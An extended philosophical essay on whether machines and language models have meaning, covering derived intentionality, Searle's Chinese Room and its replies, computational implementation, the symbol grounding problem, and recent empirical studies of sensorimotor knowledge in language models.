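Dennett's argument uses "derived" in two senses. The label "Ollie" gets its content from the owner's thoughts, which already have content. Natural selection, by Dennett's own account, represents nothing, so it has no content to pass on. It may explain how states with content came to exist, but their content could still be original, since natural selection neither uses nor interprets anyone's thoughts. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to Dennett, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa identify four claims in his discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that the two kinds do not differ, and that there is no original intentionality. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to say that people have only the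 derived kind if the two kinds are the same.

The robot example is still an objection to the view that a system's content is derived because the system was built for a purpose. Anyone who holds this view would have to say that people's content is derived too, or explain why a purpose from an engineer makes content derived when a purpose from evolution does not.

Searle could avoid this difficulty because he took it to be an empirical fact that the brain's causal features produce human intentionality. On his view, evolution explains why we have such brains, but a thought is about a horse because of what the brain does. The robot's status therefore depends on whether its machinery has equivalent causal powers, whoever built it. This position is consistent, but it is hard to apply without knowing which features of the brain matter and whether silicon has them.

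Fred Dretske agreed that when engineers give a state its function, the state's meaning depends on their purposes. But he thought a state could acquire a function of its own through learning, as when an animal learns to use an internal signal to find food. He told Dennett that people could in principle build an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. On this view, the sleeper's robot might start with derived content and develop original content over its first years.

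Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can misrepresent. Any such line looks arbitrary in an animal that keeps learning all its life. With a language model, the line can often be dated, because developers stop adjusting the weights before they release it. Dretske would still need to explain why only errors made before that date help to set the meaning.

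Dennett objected instead that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should do so too. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske was willing to deny that there are any innate concepts or beliefs, which is a serious drawback if some of an animal's representations are in place at birth.

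Fodor agreed with Searle about artifacts, so he dismissed the vending machine as irrelevant when Dennett first raised it in discussion. He was willing to accept that English words get their meaning from thoughts, but he wanted a theory that explained how thoughts have meaning without appealing to evolution or to what a state is supposed to do. He proposed that cows can cause someone to think "horse" only because horses do, while horses would cause the thought even if cows didn't. Dennett replied that this doesn't explain why the thought means *horse* rather than *horse or something that looks like one*. Whether or not Dennett is right, Fodor's condition doesn't mention who made the thinker, so it gives no reason to exclude machines in advance.

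### The photograph and the system that learns

The saved photograph is in much the same position as the two-bitser. Suppose a vet borrows it for a leaflet to illustrate a healthy cat, and Ollie turns out to be seriously underweight. The picture is then misleading in the leaflet but still accurate as the owner's picture of Ollie, even though the bits are the same in both cases. Any standard of accuracy the picture has, apart from being a faithful copy, comes from the people who use it.

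The fact trained into a language model is harder to classify. Suppose the engineers meant to write that Ollie lives near Bodø but typed "Bergen" by mistake in every sentence. When the model answers "near Bergen", it fails to do what they wanted, but it succeeds by the standard of its training, which adjusted the weights to reproduce the sentences as typed. That standard can conflict with the engineers' intentions even though they chose the procedure that set it. As described, however, it is only a standard for matching text, like the laptop's standard for a good copy. For the model's state to be about Ollie in its own right, its training or later use would have to supply a standard that concerns Ollie himself.

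## The Chinese Room argument

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle also argued that no program could by itself give a computer's states content of their own. His argument, the Chinese Room, began as a response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people will say he did not eat it, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

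Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked alone in a room. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules for handing back certain symbols in response. The rules are formal, meaning that he can identify the symbols by shape alone. He doesn't know that the batches are a restaurant script, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. With the Chinese stories, he does everything a computer does when it runs the rules as a program, so Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand them either.

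### What the argument is aimed at

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He also thought that some machines, including brains, can think. He even accepted that a digital computer can think, in the sense that people can be described as running any number of programs, and people think. He denied only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs a certain program.

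Searle also makes no prediction about how well computers will talk, because he assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. He does reject the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. His reason is that the man in the room would pass in both English and Chinese even though he understands only English.

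The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the argument against strong AI in two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle needs only one case, because a single exception refutes a claim about *any* system. The details of Schank's programs don't matter, since a person could follow any other formal rules with as little understanding. But the case is an exception only if Searle is the system that runs the program, and many critics think he is only part of it.

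### The formal version

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

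Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. The argument is valid, and the room is meant to support its premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. In Scientific American (1990), Searle called it a "simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI that anyone can try.

A single case of syntax without semantics would show that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The room is such a case only if nothing in it understands Chinese, and Searle can report only that he doesn't. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* calls the premise that syntax is not sufficient a "simple logical truth", in which case the room only illustrates it. Searle is probably right about symbols on paper. A logician who invents a formal language writes the rules for its symbols first and says separately what they stand for, and the same rules can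 fit several interpretations. Likewise, the four-unit network's sums were the same for a picture and for a vet's notes.

A running program is more than symbols on paper, though, because running it requires a physical machine whose states cause one another. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because anyone who follows the recipe also uses flour and an oven.

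Searle had anticipated this objection. He argued that any physical property of one machine is irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on another machine that lacks the property. One of his examples is a computer, described by Joseph Weizenbaum, made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that voltages produce understanding. It is weaker against someone who points to what all these machines have in common, the pattern in which their states cause one another. The dispute is largely about whether understanding depends on material, as being a cake does, or only on pattern, as a game of chess does.

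### The systems reply

People who give the systems reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they think that the whole system does. They compare the man to a computer's processor, which is only one component of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the notes he makes. They deny that the program can run without producing understanding in the system, so they reject the second premise of the argument against strong AI. They also deny that the room supports the premise about syntax and semantics.

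An older example makes this reply more plausible. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program that a person carries out by hand. The operator needn't know how to play chess, or even that the symbols he writes down are moves. An opponent would still receive good moves, and it would be odd to say that nothing was playing chess just because the operator had never heard of the game.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and the symbols and do all the work in his head. He would contain the whole system and still not know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Some critics suggested that he would have two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if having an input, an output and a program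 in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

But a part can do things that the whole person can't. Jack Copeland points out that modules in the brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the catcher could not solve them. David Cole argues that if someone asked in Chinese how tall the speaker was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers wouldn't describe Searle, and his memories and opinions wouldn't influence them. Cole concludes that any understanding the program creates would belong to someone other than Searle, even if both depend on the same brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that such understanding could exist without affecting Searle's own consciousness.

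Searle accused his critics of assuming that the system understands. They only need to show that it might understand to block his argument, though the complaint would be fair if they were trying to prove that it does. Cole's example shows that the man's ignorance is poor evidence about whether anyone else understands. Searle's comparison with the stomach is a weaker objection, since a stomach can't answer questions in Chinese.

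### The robot reply

The man has never seen anything that the Chinese symbols refer to, except by coincidence. According to the robot reply, the computer may therefore need a body. A robot with a camera, arms and legs could look at hamburgers and pick them up, and its symbols might then be about them. Searle noted that anyone who gives this reply has already accepted that manipulating formal symbols is not enough for understanding. The reply is therefore compatible with every premise of the formal version and with its conclusion. Its defenders deny the further claim that connecting the computer to the world would add no understanding.

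Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to match.

Fodor replied that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between a symbol and a thing, but that this doesn't show every other sort is wrong too. He admitted that nobody yet knew what the right sort was. The man's ignorance also matters less if content is relational, in the way that a burn is a sunburn because the sun caused it. A state could then be about cats because of how it is connected to them, even if nothing inside the machine knows of the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle would not be guilty of anything if the robot destroyed much of Tokyo while he followed his rules, because he would not be the one acting.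 Stevan Harnad, who later turned the room into a puzzle about a Chinese dictionary, agrees that symbols need such connections but thinks that a robot with them could still lack the feeling of understanding.

### The brain simulator

According to the brain simulator reply, Schank's script may have been the wrong kind of program. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Supporters of the reply think this program would be sufficient for understanding even if Schank's was not, so they reject the general premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. They also ask how anyone could deny that the simulation understands without denying that the speaker does.

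Searle replaced the simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in her brain, and the man looks up in his rule book which valves to turn. Chinese answers come out at the end, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands them. Searle argued that the pipes reproduce the formal structure of her brain activity but not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

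The comparison is of limited help because some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add numbers. The pipes example also relies on different evidence from the original room. In the room, Searle handled all the symbols himself and could report that he understood nothing. In the pipes example, most of the processing happens in the pipes, and he relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand.

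In another objection to Searle, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would go on talking exactly as before. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, she would eventually stop meaning anything by her words, and what sounded like speech would only be noise. It is hard to say when this would happen. Searle could answer that the outcome depends on whether the chips have the same causal powers as the cells, but he would still have to say what those powers are, beyond the effects that one cell has on another.

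Searle agreed that people would attribute a mind to a robot that had a simulated brain and behaved just like a human being. But he thought they should stop doing so once they learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. His critics think that learning how the robot works would not be a reason to stop, since individual neurons also seem mindless.

### Other minds

We judge that other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so perhaps we should judge the room in the same way. Those who give this argument, known as the other minds reply, reject the claim that Searle could run the program without understanding any Chinese. Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He said we must be attributing more than computation and its output, since those can occur without understanding. But the room was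 supposed to establish that they can, so he can't assume it in answering someone who doubts it.

A defender of Searle has a better answer to the other minds reply. If someone asks Searle in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no. If someone asks in Chinese, the answer that comes out is yes. So the behaviour is evidence both for and against understanding Chinese, unless the two answers come from different minds, in which case the other minds reply depends on the virtual mind reply.

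The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an evolutionary argument against Searle. If creatures that don't understand could behave just like those that do, natural selection could not have distinguished between them, which makes it puzzling that understanding matters at all. This argument is not decisive, because understanding may be how human brains produce sensible speech, even if some other mechanism could produce it too. Similarly, birds evolved to fly by flapping their wings, although aeroplanes fly without doing so.

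### The luminous room

In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle with a parallel argument about light. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. The conclusion is that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. To support this, an imagined proponent of the argument waves a magnet in a dark room and points out that the room stays dark.

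James Clerk Maxwell had correctly proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A moving magnet produces such waves, but someone waving it by hand might move it back and forth only a few times a second, while visible light requires several hundred trillion oscillations a second. The Churchlands accepted that the Chinese Room understands nothing, but denied that failing to see understanding in the room supports the premise that syntax is never sufficient for semantics.

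Searle held that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain light, while formal symbols have no such powers. In his 1980 paper, he had allowed symbols only the power to produce the next stage of the program when a machine is running. The two cases do differ in this way, but that doesn't justify the intuition. The magnet example shows that something can be present without being apparent to an onlooker, but not that understanding is present in the room. Nobody has a theory of understanding comparable to Maxwell's equations that could settle whether it is.

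Steven Pinker thinks the room, like the waving magnet, misleads us because it is so slow. Dennett goes further and argues that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that takes a year to notice a predator won't survive. Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

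### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle later decided that he had conceded too much by treating a program's syntax as a plain fact about the computer. He argued that a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. The wall behind him, he said, has so many moving molecules that some pattern in it must match the formal structure of WordStar, an early word processor. On the textbook definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

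The Chinese Room was meant to show that symbols don't get their meaning from the rules for handling them. The wall example is meant to go further and show that physics alone doesn't make something a symbol. If that's right, the claim that the brain is a computer is empty rather than false, because everything would count as a computer.

Hilary Putnam had given a more careful argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. Call its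 states during the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇, and define

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system runs every such automaton.

The four-unit network shows what is wrong with this. We could match a wall to the network's run from the damaged pattern to p by letting the wall's state at 12:00 stand for the damaged pattern and all its later states stand for p. The wall would then seem to have recalled p. But if the cue had been (+1, −1, +1, +1), the network would have settled on −p. The matching doesn't specify what state the wall would have had to be in at 12:00 to represent that cue, and it gives no reason to expect that −p would have followed.

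Chalmers therefore requires that a system would make the right transitions even in circumstances that never arise. The rock fails this requirement in two ways. A slight change in its surroundings could have sent it from a into some state other than b. An automaton also usually has transitions that a particular run doesn't use, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

These counterfactual conditions are not enough by themselves. Chalmers shows that a system can run every automaton that takes no inputs if it contains a clock that reliably passes through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Adding inputs helps, but a system that records all its inputs could still satisfy the conditions for many automata with the same behaviour. Even an infinite version of Block's lookup table might then run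 the same automaton as a person.

Chalmers also requires separate physical parts to correspond to separate parts of the program. For the four-unit network, that means four distinct regions of the wall, each with one state for +1 and another for −1. From each of the sixteen possible combinations of states, every region would have to change as its unit does. An ordinary wall won't meet this condition. A system could still meet it if every part recorded the whole history of all the others, but with three parts, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after a hundred steps. Chalmers admits that even such a system doesn't seem to really run the program, so his definition needs a further condition.

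Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation might rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. He thought the deeper problem would remain, because a physical pattern becomes a computation only when someone uses or interprets it as one, just as a natural object shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for someone who sits on it. Chalmers replies that observers can choose which of a system's programs to describe, but not which programs it runs. This seems right, because whether the sixteen transitions occur doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation, although describing the result as a memory does require a person.

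Some philosophers doubt that the unused transitions can matter so much. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker form of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing a program. Maudlin asks whether blocking a connection that a machine isn't using could change what the machine experiences at that moment. If not, it is unclear why experience should depend on that connection at all.

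Chalmers also applies his account to the Chinese Room. The man's brain has one causal organisation and the marks on his paper have another, so Chalmers expects two minds. This follows only if the right causal organisation is sufficient for a mind, which Searle denies. Chalmers describes his account of what it takes to run a program as the easy half of the story. The account makes syntax a matter of fact, but doesn't explain how anything with that syntax gets its content.

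### The room as a store of symbols

The man in the room stores and retrieves symbols very well, never losing a sheet or mistaking one symbol for another. If Searle's argument works, storing symbols and retrieving them at the right moment is not enough to understand them, even as part of a process that answers new questions, which is far more than the laptop does with the photograph of Ollie.

Even if the argument fails, it doesn't follow that retrieval is enough. A clerk in a smaller room might receive a number, open the drawer with that number on it and hand back the sheet inside, which happens to describe Ollie in Chinese. Someone who thinks that Searle's room understands Chinese can point to how the program combines a story with a script to work out that the man didn't eat his hamburger. The clerk's room does nothing like this. It also has no camera or simulated neurons, so none of the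 replies to Searle gives any reason to think that the drawers, or the clerk and drawers together, understand anything about cats.

Storage does help answer the wall argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland held that something can be a symbol in a complex system only if there are definite processes for writing it and reading it back. The bits on a laptop's drive pass this test, unlike the molecules in a wall, so the laptop does contain symbols, regardless of what they are about.

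The argument also doesn't settle whether anything in the room represents a hamburger, since representation doesn't require understanding. The story on the man's sheet has derived content. The notes he makes while following the rules might be about hamburgers or about nothing, and he wouldn't understand them in either case. Dennett makes a related objection, that Searle confuses getting meaning from syntax with getting *awareness* of meaning from it.

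### Networks that follow no written rules

Schank's team wrote their programs and database by hand, whereas a language model's weights come from training. The argument still applies to trained networks, since the man could run one by doing its arithmetic. His rule book would consist of the weights and instructions for multiplying and adding. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion of these operations for each token, so at one operation a second he would take over 6,000 years to produce one. He would then copy out a Chinese character and still have no idea what it meant. Searle intended the argument to cover any simulation of the mind that a Turing machine could run, however the program was produced.

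The Churchlands and Andy Clark still thought the difference between the two kinds of program mattered. They agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's, which manipulate sentence-like strings according to explicit rules. But Clark argued that brains work because of flexible structure at a much finer scale, which networks can share and Schank's programs could not. Searle responded by imagining a gym full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the work of one unit in a network. Copeland objected that the whole gym might understand Chinese even if none of the people in it does. This is the systems reply again, and replacing the room with a gym does nothing more to answer it.

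Searle traced any apparent intentionality in a computer to the people who program and use it, but the engineers who train a language model may not know the language it answers in. His supporters could instead trace it to the people who wrote the training text, while Dretske's supporters could say that the model's meaning comes from the learning itself.

Greater fluency doesn't settle this either. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room as useless because he considered a program that could converse so well to be science fiction. Language models have made that objection obsolete, but they don't refute Searle, whose argument already assumes that the program answers perfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that people understand quantum mechanics. People can use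 its equations to make predictions without deeply grasping why the equations are as they are. Her argument is plausible if understanding comes in degrees and consists partly in what someone can do with a subject. Searle also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, but he held that the computer has none.

Asking a model whether it understands language does little to settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes ChatGPT output from 2024 that includes a claim to understand English words and then, in reply to a question about Searle, a claim to lack genuine comprehension. People have written both kinds of sentence many times, and a model trained on their writing could produce either one whether or not it was true.

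If the man did the calculations of the model trained on sentences about Ollie's lighthouse, he would write "near Bergen" in Chinese without learning that there is a cat. He would also notice no difference between weights that carried information about Ollie and weights that only linked words to other words. To find out which kind of weights the model has, someone would have to examine how its states are connected to one another and to the world outside the room.

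## The symbol grounding problem

Suppose the man in the Chinese Room tries to learn what his symbols mean from a dictionary written in Chinese for Chinese readers. Whenever he looks up a symbol, he finds more symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared this to riding a merry-go-round. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in that position. He thought that giving it all of Chinese literature would not help, because that is only more symbols.

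The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how a system's symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols, without an interpreter to supply it. Harnad agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. But while Searle wanted to refute a claim about computers, Harnad wanted to explain how symbols get their meaning, and expected to succeed. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's argument covers only programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, such as Schank's, while Searle's also covers neural networks. Harnad thought a network escapes the problem as long as it isn't meant to be a symbol system. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several later writers disagree and extend the problem to other forms of representation. They have a point about language models, which compute with lists of numbers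 but take in and produce words. Calling such a model a network doesn't explain what connects the word "cat" with cats.

Fodor and others had answered that a symbol system needs only the right connection to the world. Harnad objected that this leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved. Connecting a camera is much easier than picking out the cats from everything else it might show.

### Harnad's four steps

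Harnad's own proposal starts from the senses. A horse standing in front of someone casts a shape on the retina, and the first step is to store a copy of that shape. Harnad called such copies iconic representations. A system can judge how alike two horses look by laying one copy over another. It can't yet tell that they are horses, because there are endlessly many such copies, and those of horses shade gradually into those of mules and donkeys.

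In the second step, a detector discards most of the copy and keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things a learner might confuse with them. Harnad thought learners acquire most of their detectors from experience. He suggested that a neural network could learn one by guessing a name, receiving feedback and adjusting its weights. In the third step, the system attaches a symbol, such as "horse", to the detector's output.

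The fourth step is to define new symbols by combining old ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify a zebra the first time she sees one. The same method works for unicorns, which no one has ever seen. "Unicorn" gets its meaning from "horse" and "horn", and these get theirs from things people have seen.

Harnad did not think the early steps produce meaning. A copy of a horse's shape, he wrote, no more means the horse than the image in a camera does. Even the name "horse" is at first only a response the system makes when a horse is present. It starts to mean something when the system can combine it with other names into statements. Harnad proposed testing a system by checking whether its symbols combine in this way and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. He admitted that passing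 would not guarantee subjective meaning.

Harnad's own example of gold raises a difficulty. People might first attach the word "gold" to features that iron pyrites, or fool's gold, also has. Harnad accepted that "gold" could still be the right word for real gold, even if every sample so far had been pyrites, because gold was what people had been trying to pick out. That is plausible, but then the word's reference depends on what people were trying to pick out rather than on the detector, and their trying is already about gold.

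### How many words must come from outside

Once a learner has some grounded words, definitions can supply others. Researchers have calculated how few she could start with, by treating a dictionary as a network of arrows that run from each defining word to the word it defines. They leave out grammatical words such as "a" and "that". Here is a dictionary of six words:

| Word | Definition | Arrows from |
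|---|---|---|
| cat | one that purrs and is after mice | purr, mouse |
| purr | to do as a cat does | cat |
| mouse | what a cat is after | cat |
| kitten | one that will be a cat | cat |
| mouser | a cat for mice | cat, mouse |
| catnip | what a cat purrs at | cat, purr |

A reader who knows none of the six words goes from "cat" to "purr" and back to "cat". But if she has learned to recognise cats by meeting some, she can work out "purr", "mouse" and "kitten" at once, and then "mouser" and "catnip". Knowing only "purr" would not be enough, because "cat" and "mouse" would still depend on each other.

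Blondin Massé and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, proved the general rule. A set U of known words is enough to learn all the others exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle C of definitions, or

U ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every C.

The reader can't learn any word in a circle from definitions if she knows none of the words in it. If she knows at least one word in every circle, the unknown words form no circle among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition that uses only known words. She learns that word and repeats the process.

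Finding the smallest such set is a hard computing problem, since the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the dictionary. It helps to begin by removing words that define nothing else. In the example, "kitten", "mouser" and "catnip" go, leaving a kernel of "cat", "purr" and "mouse". Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied the method to four English dictionaries:

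| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries are close to the minimum, but not exact, because the computers could not finish the search. Even so, at most about 1.5% of the words are enough to define all the rest. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are meant for learners and supposedly define everything with a basic vocabulary of 2,000 words. The researchers found that both also used words outside that vocabulary, though a few hundred well-chosen words would have been enough. Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets, so no particular 373 words are essential. Words in the kernel tend to be more common than the rest, and people learn them younger.

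These numbers are probably too low for a real learner. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order, so "a dog that bites a man" and "a man that bites a dog" would count as the same definition. Definitions are also imprecise, since "to do as a cat does" fits scratching the sofa as well as purring. And the calculation only shows how far grounding could spread from some words to others. A laptop can store the whole Cambridge dictionary and return any entry without having any grounded words to start from.

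### Meaning from the designer

Harnad's network learns from feedback, and whoever gives the feedback already knows what a horse is. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi thought this was cheating. In a 2005 review of fifteen years of attempts to solve the problem, they set out the zero semantical commitment condition. Designers may give a system senses, memory and the ability to compute, but they may not build in meanings at the start, and nobody may supply them later. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that none of the proposals they reviewed, including Harnad's, met this condition.

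Vincent Müller later argued that nothing could meet this condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution. Children probably don't meet it, since they are born with a tendency to look at faces, and they learn words from adults who already know what those words mean. The condition seems to repeat the mistake in the second premise of the argument from assigned meaning. A milder requirement would allow a teacher to help connect a symbol to a thing, provided that the connection then holds without anyone's interpretation.

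In 2008, Luc Steels claimed that the problem had been solved, citing experiments in which robots invented their own words. In the best known of these, the Talking Heads experiment, pairs of robotic cameras looked at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One robot chose a shape, found a category that distinguished it from the others, such as "red" or "on the left", and produced a word for that category. The other robot used the word to guess the shape. If the guess was right, both strengthened their link between the word and the category. If it was wrong, they weakened the link, and the first robot pointed out the shape. Robots that lacked a suitable word or category made a new one. After thousands of these games, the robots largely agreed on a vocabulary.

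This experiment fails the strict condition, since Steels and his colleagues wrote the rules of the game and decided what counted as winning. It does much better on the milder one, because the robots would go on using their word for red for red things even if a visitor decided that it meant "Tuesday". The two cameras also viewed the whiteboard from different positions, so the robots could succeed only if a word tracked something common to both images. That is some reason to think the words were about the shapes and not just about patterns in one camera. But the robots used their words only in this game, and naming a few shapes on a whiteboard falls far short of the human range of abilities that Harnad had in mind.

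### The octopus on the cable

Steels's robots could see what they were naming, but in 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked what a system could learn from text alone. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and write to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and gradually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is and can only send the kind of praise that B used to send. Finally, A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with the sticks she has, and the octopus can't help.

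Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn meaning.

Their example also suggested that such a system would fail to give useful advice about the bear, and this has not held up well. When they gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the replies were useless, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. Most of these chatbots haven't learned from form alone, since they were also trained on pictures and people's ratings of their answers. They were also trained on much more text about bears than two islanders are likely to write, but Bender and Koller meant their conclusion to hold for any amount of text. They can reply, as Searle would, that good answers don't prove understanding, but then the octopus's failure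 with the bear doesn't support their conclusion either.

Some critics reject the definition and hold that relations among words can provide meaning. Others accept that words need some connection to things but deny that it has to be direct. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites Ellie Pavlick's argument for this view and experiments in which she and Roma Patel found that models trained only on text could apply words such as "left" and "right" to navigation problems.

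*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a less generous explanation of the chatbots' success. People who had seen bears wrote the training text, so it already contains the results of their grounding, and a model can use these without having any grounding of its own. On this view, language models avoid the problem without solving it. This explains the good advice well, but people also rely on the grounding of others. Most people who know what to do about a bear learned it from someone else's words and have never met one. Unlike the octopus, they have seen sticks and large animals, and the dictionary studies suggest that a little direct experience could ground many other words.

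### What text recovers

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the sensory side of a concept a model can learn from text. They compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models. Seven of the scales covered properties such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six covered the senses (for example, how much one experiences a flower by smelling it), and five covered movements of parts of the body. A model passed on a scale if its agreement with individual people was not significantly lower than those people's agreement with one another. Models passed in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4, which had also been trained on images, accounted for all six passes on the senses and movement.

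Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, improved a model's sensorimotor ratings without giving it any new senses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on people's ratings, then compared which words the model and people treated as similar. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the result for English words rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Even training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.577. Since the model had received only more text and numbers, its low score before training doesn't show that models rate smells badly because they can't smell, and the improvement doesn't show that the word "flower" is now connected to flowers. Fine-tuning on a question-and-answer task helped much less, which suggests that the model had partly learned how to fill in this kind of questionnaire.

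Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. People tend to mention feelings and inner states, while the models produced more words that are merely associated with the noun. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better. But when the researchers asked for ratings instead, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. The models had evidently learned much about which words people connect with sights and feelings, but did not use that knowledge as people do when answering freely.

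All of these experiments measure how closely a model resembles people, which isn't quite the same as grounding. A real octopus has plenty of direct contact with crabs but presumably associates very different things with them than we do.

### Would a camera be enough?

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the rating scales most closely related to vision. In the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), agreement with people about how visual a word is rose from 0.27 to 0.76. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, but only 26% between two Google models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies had also made changes other than adding images and had published few details.

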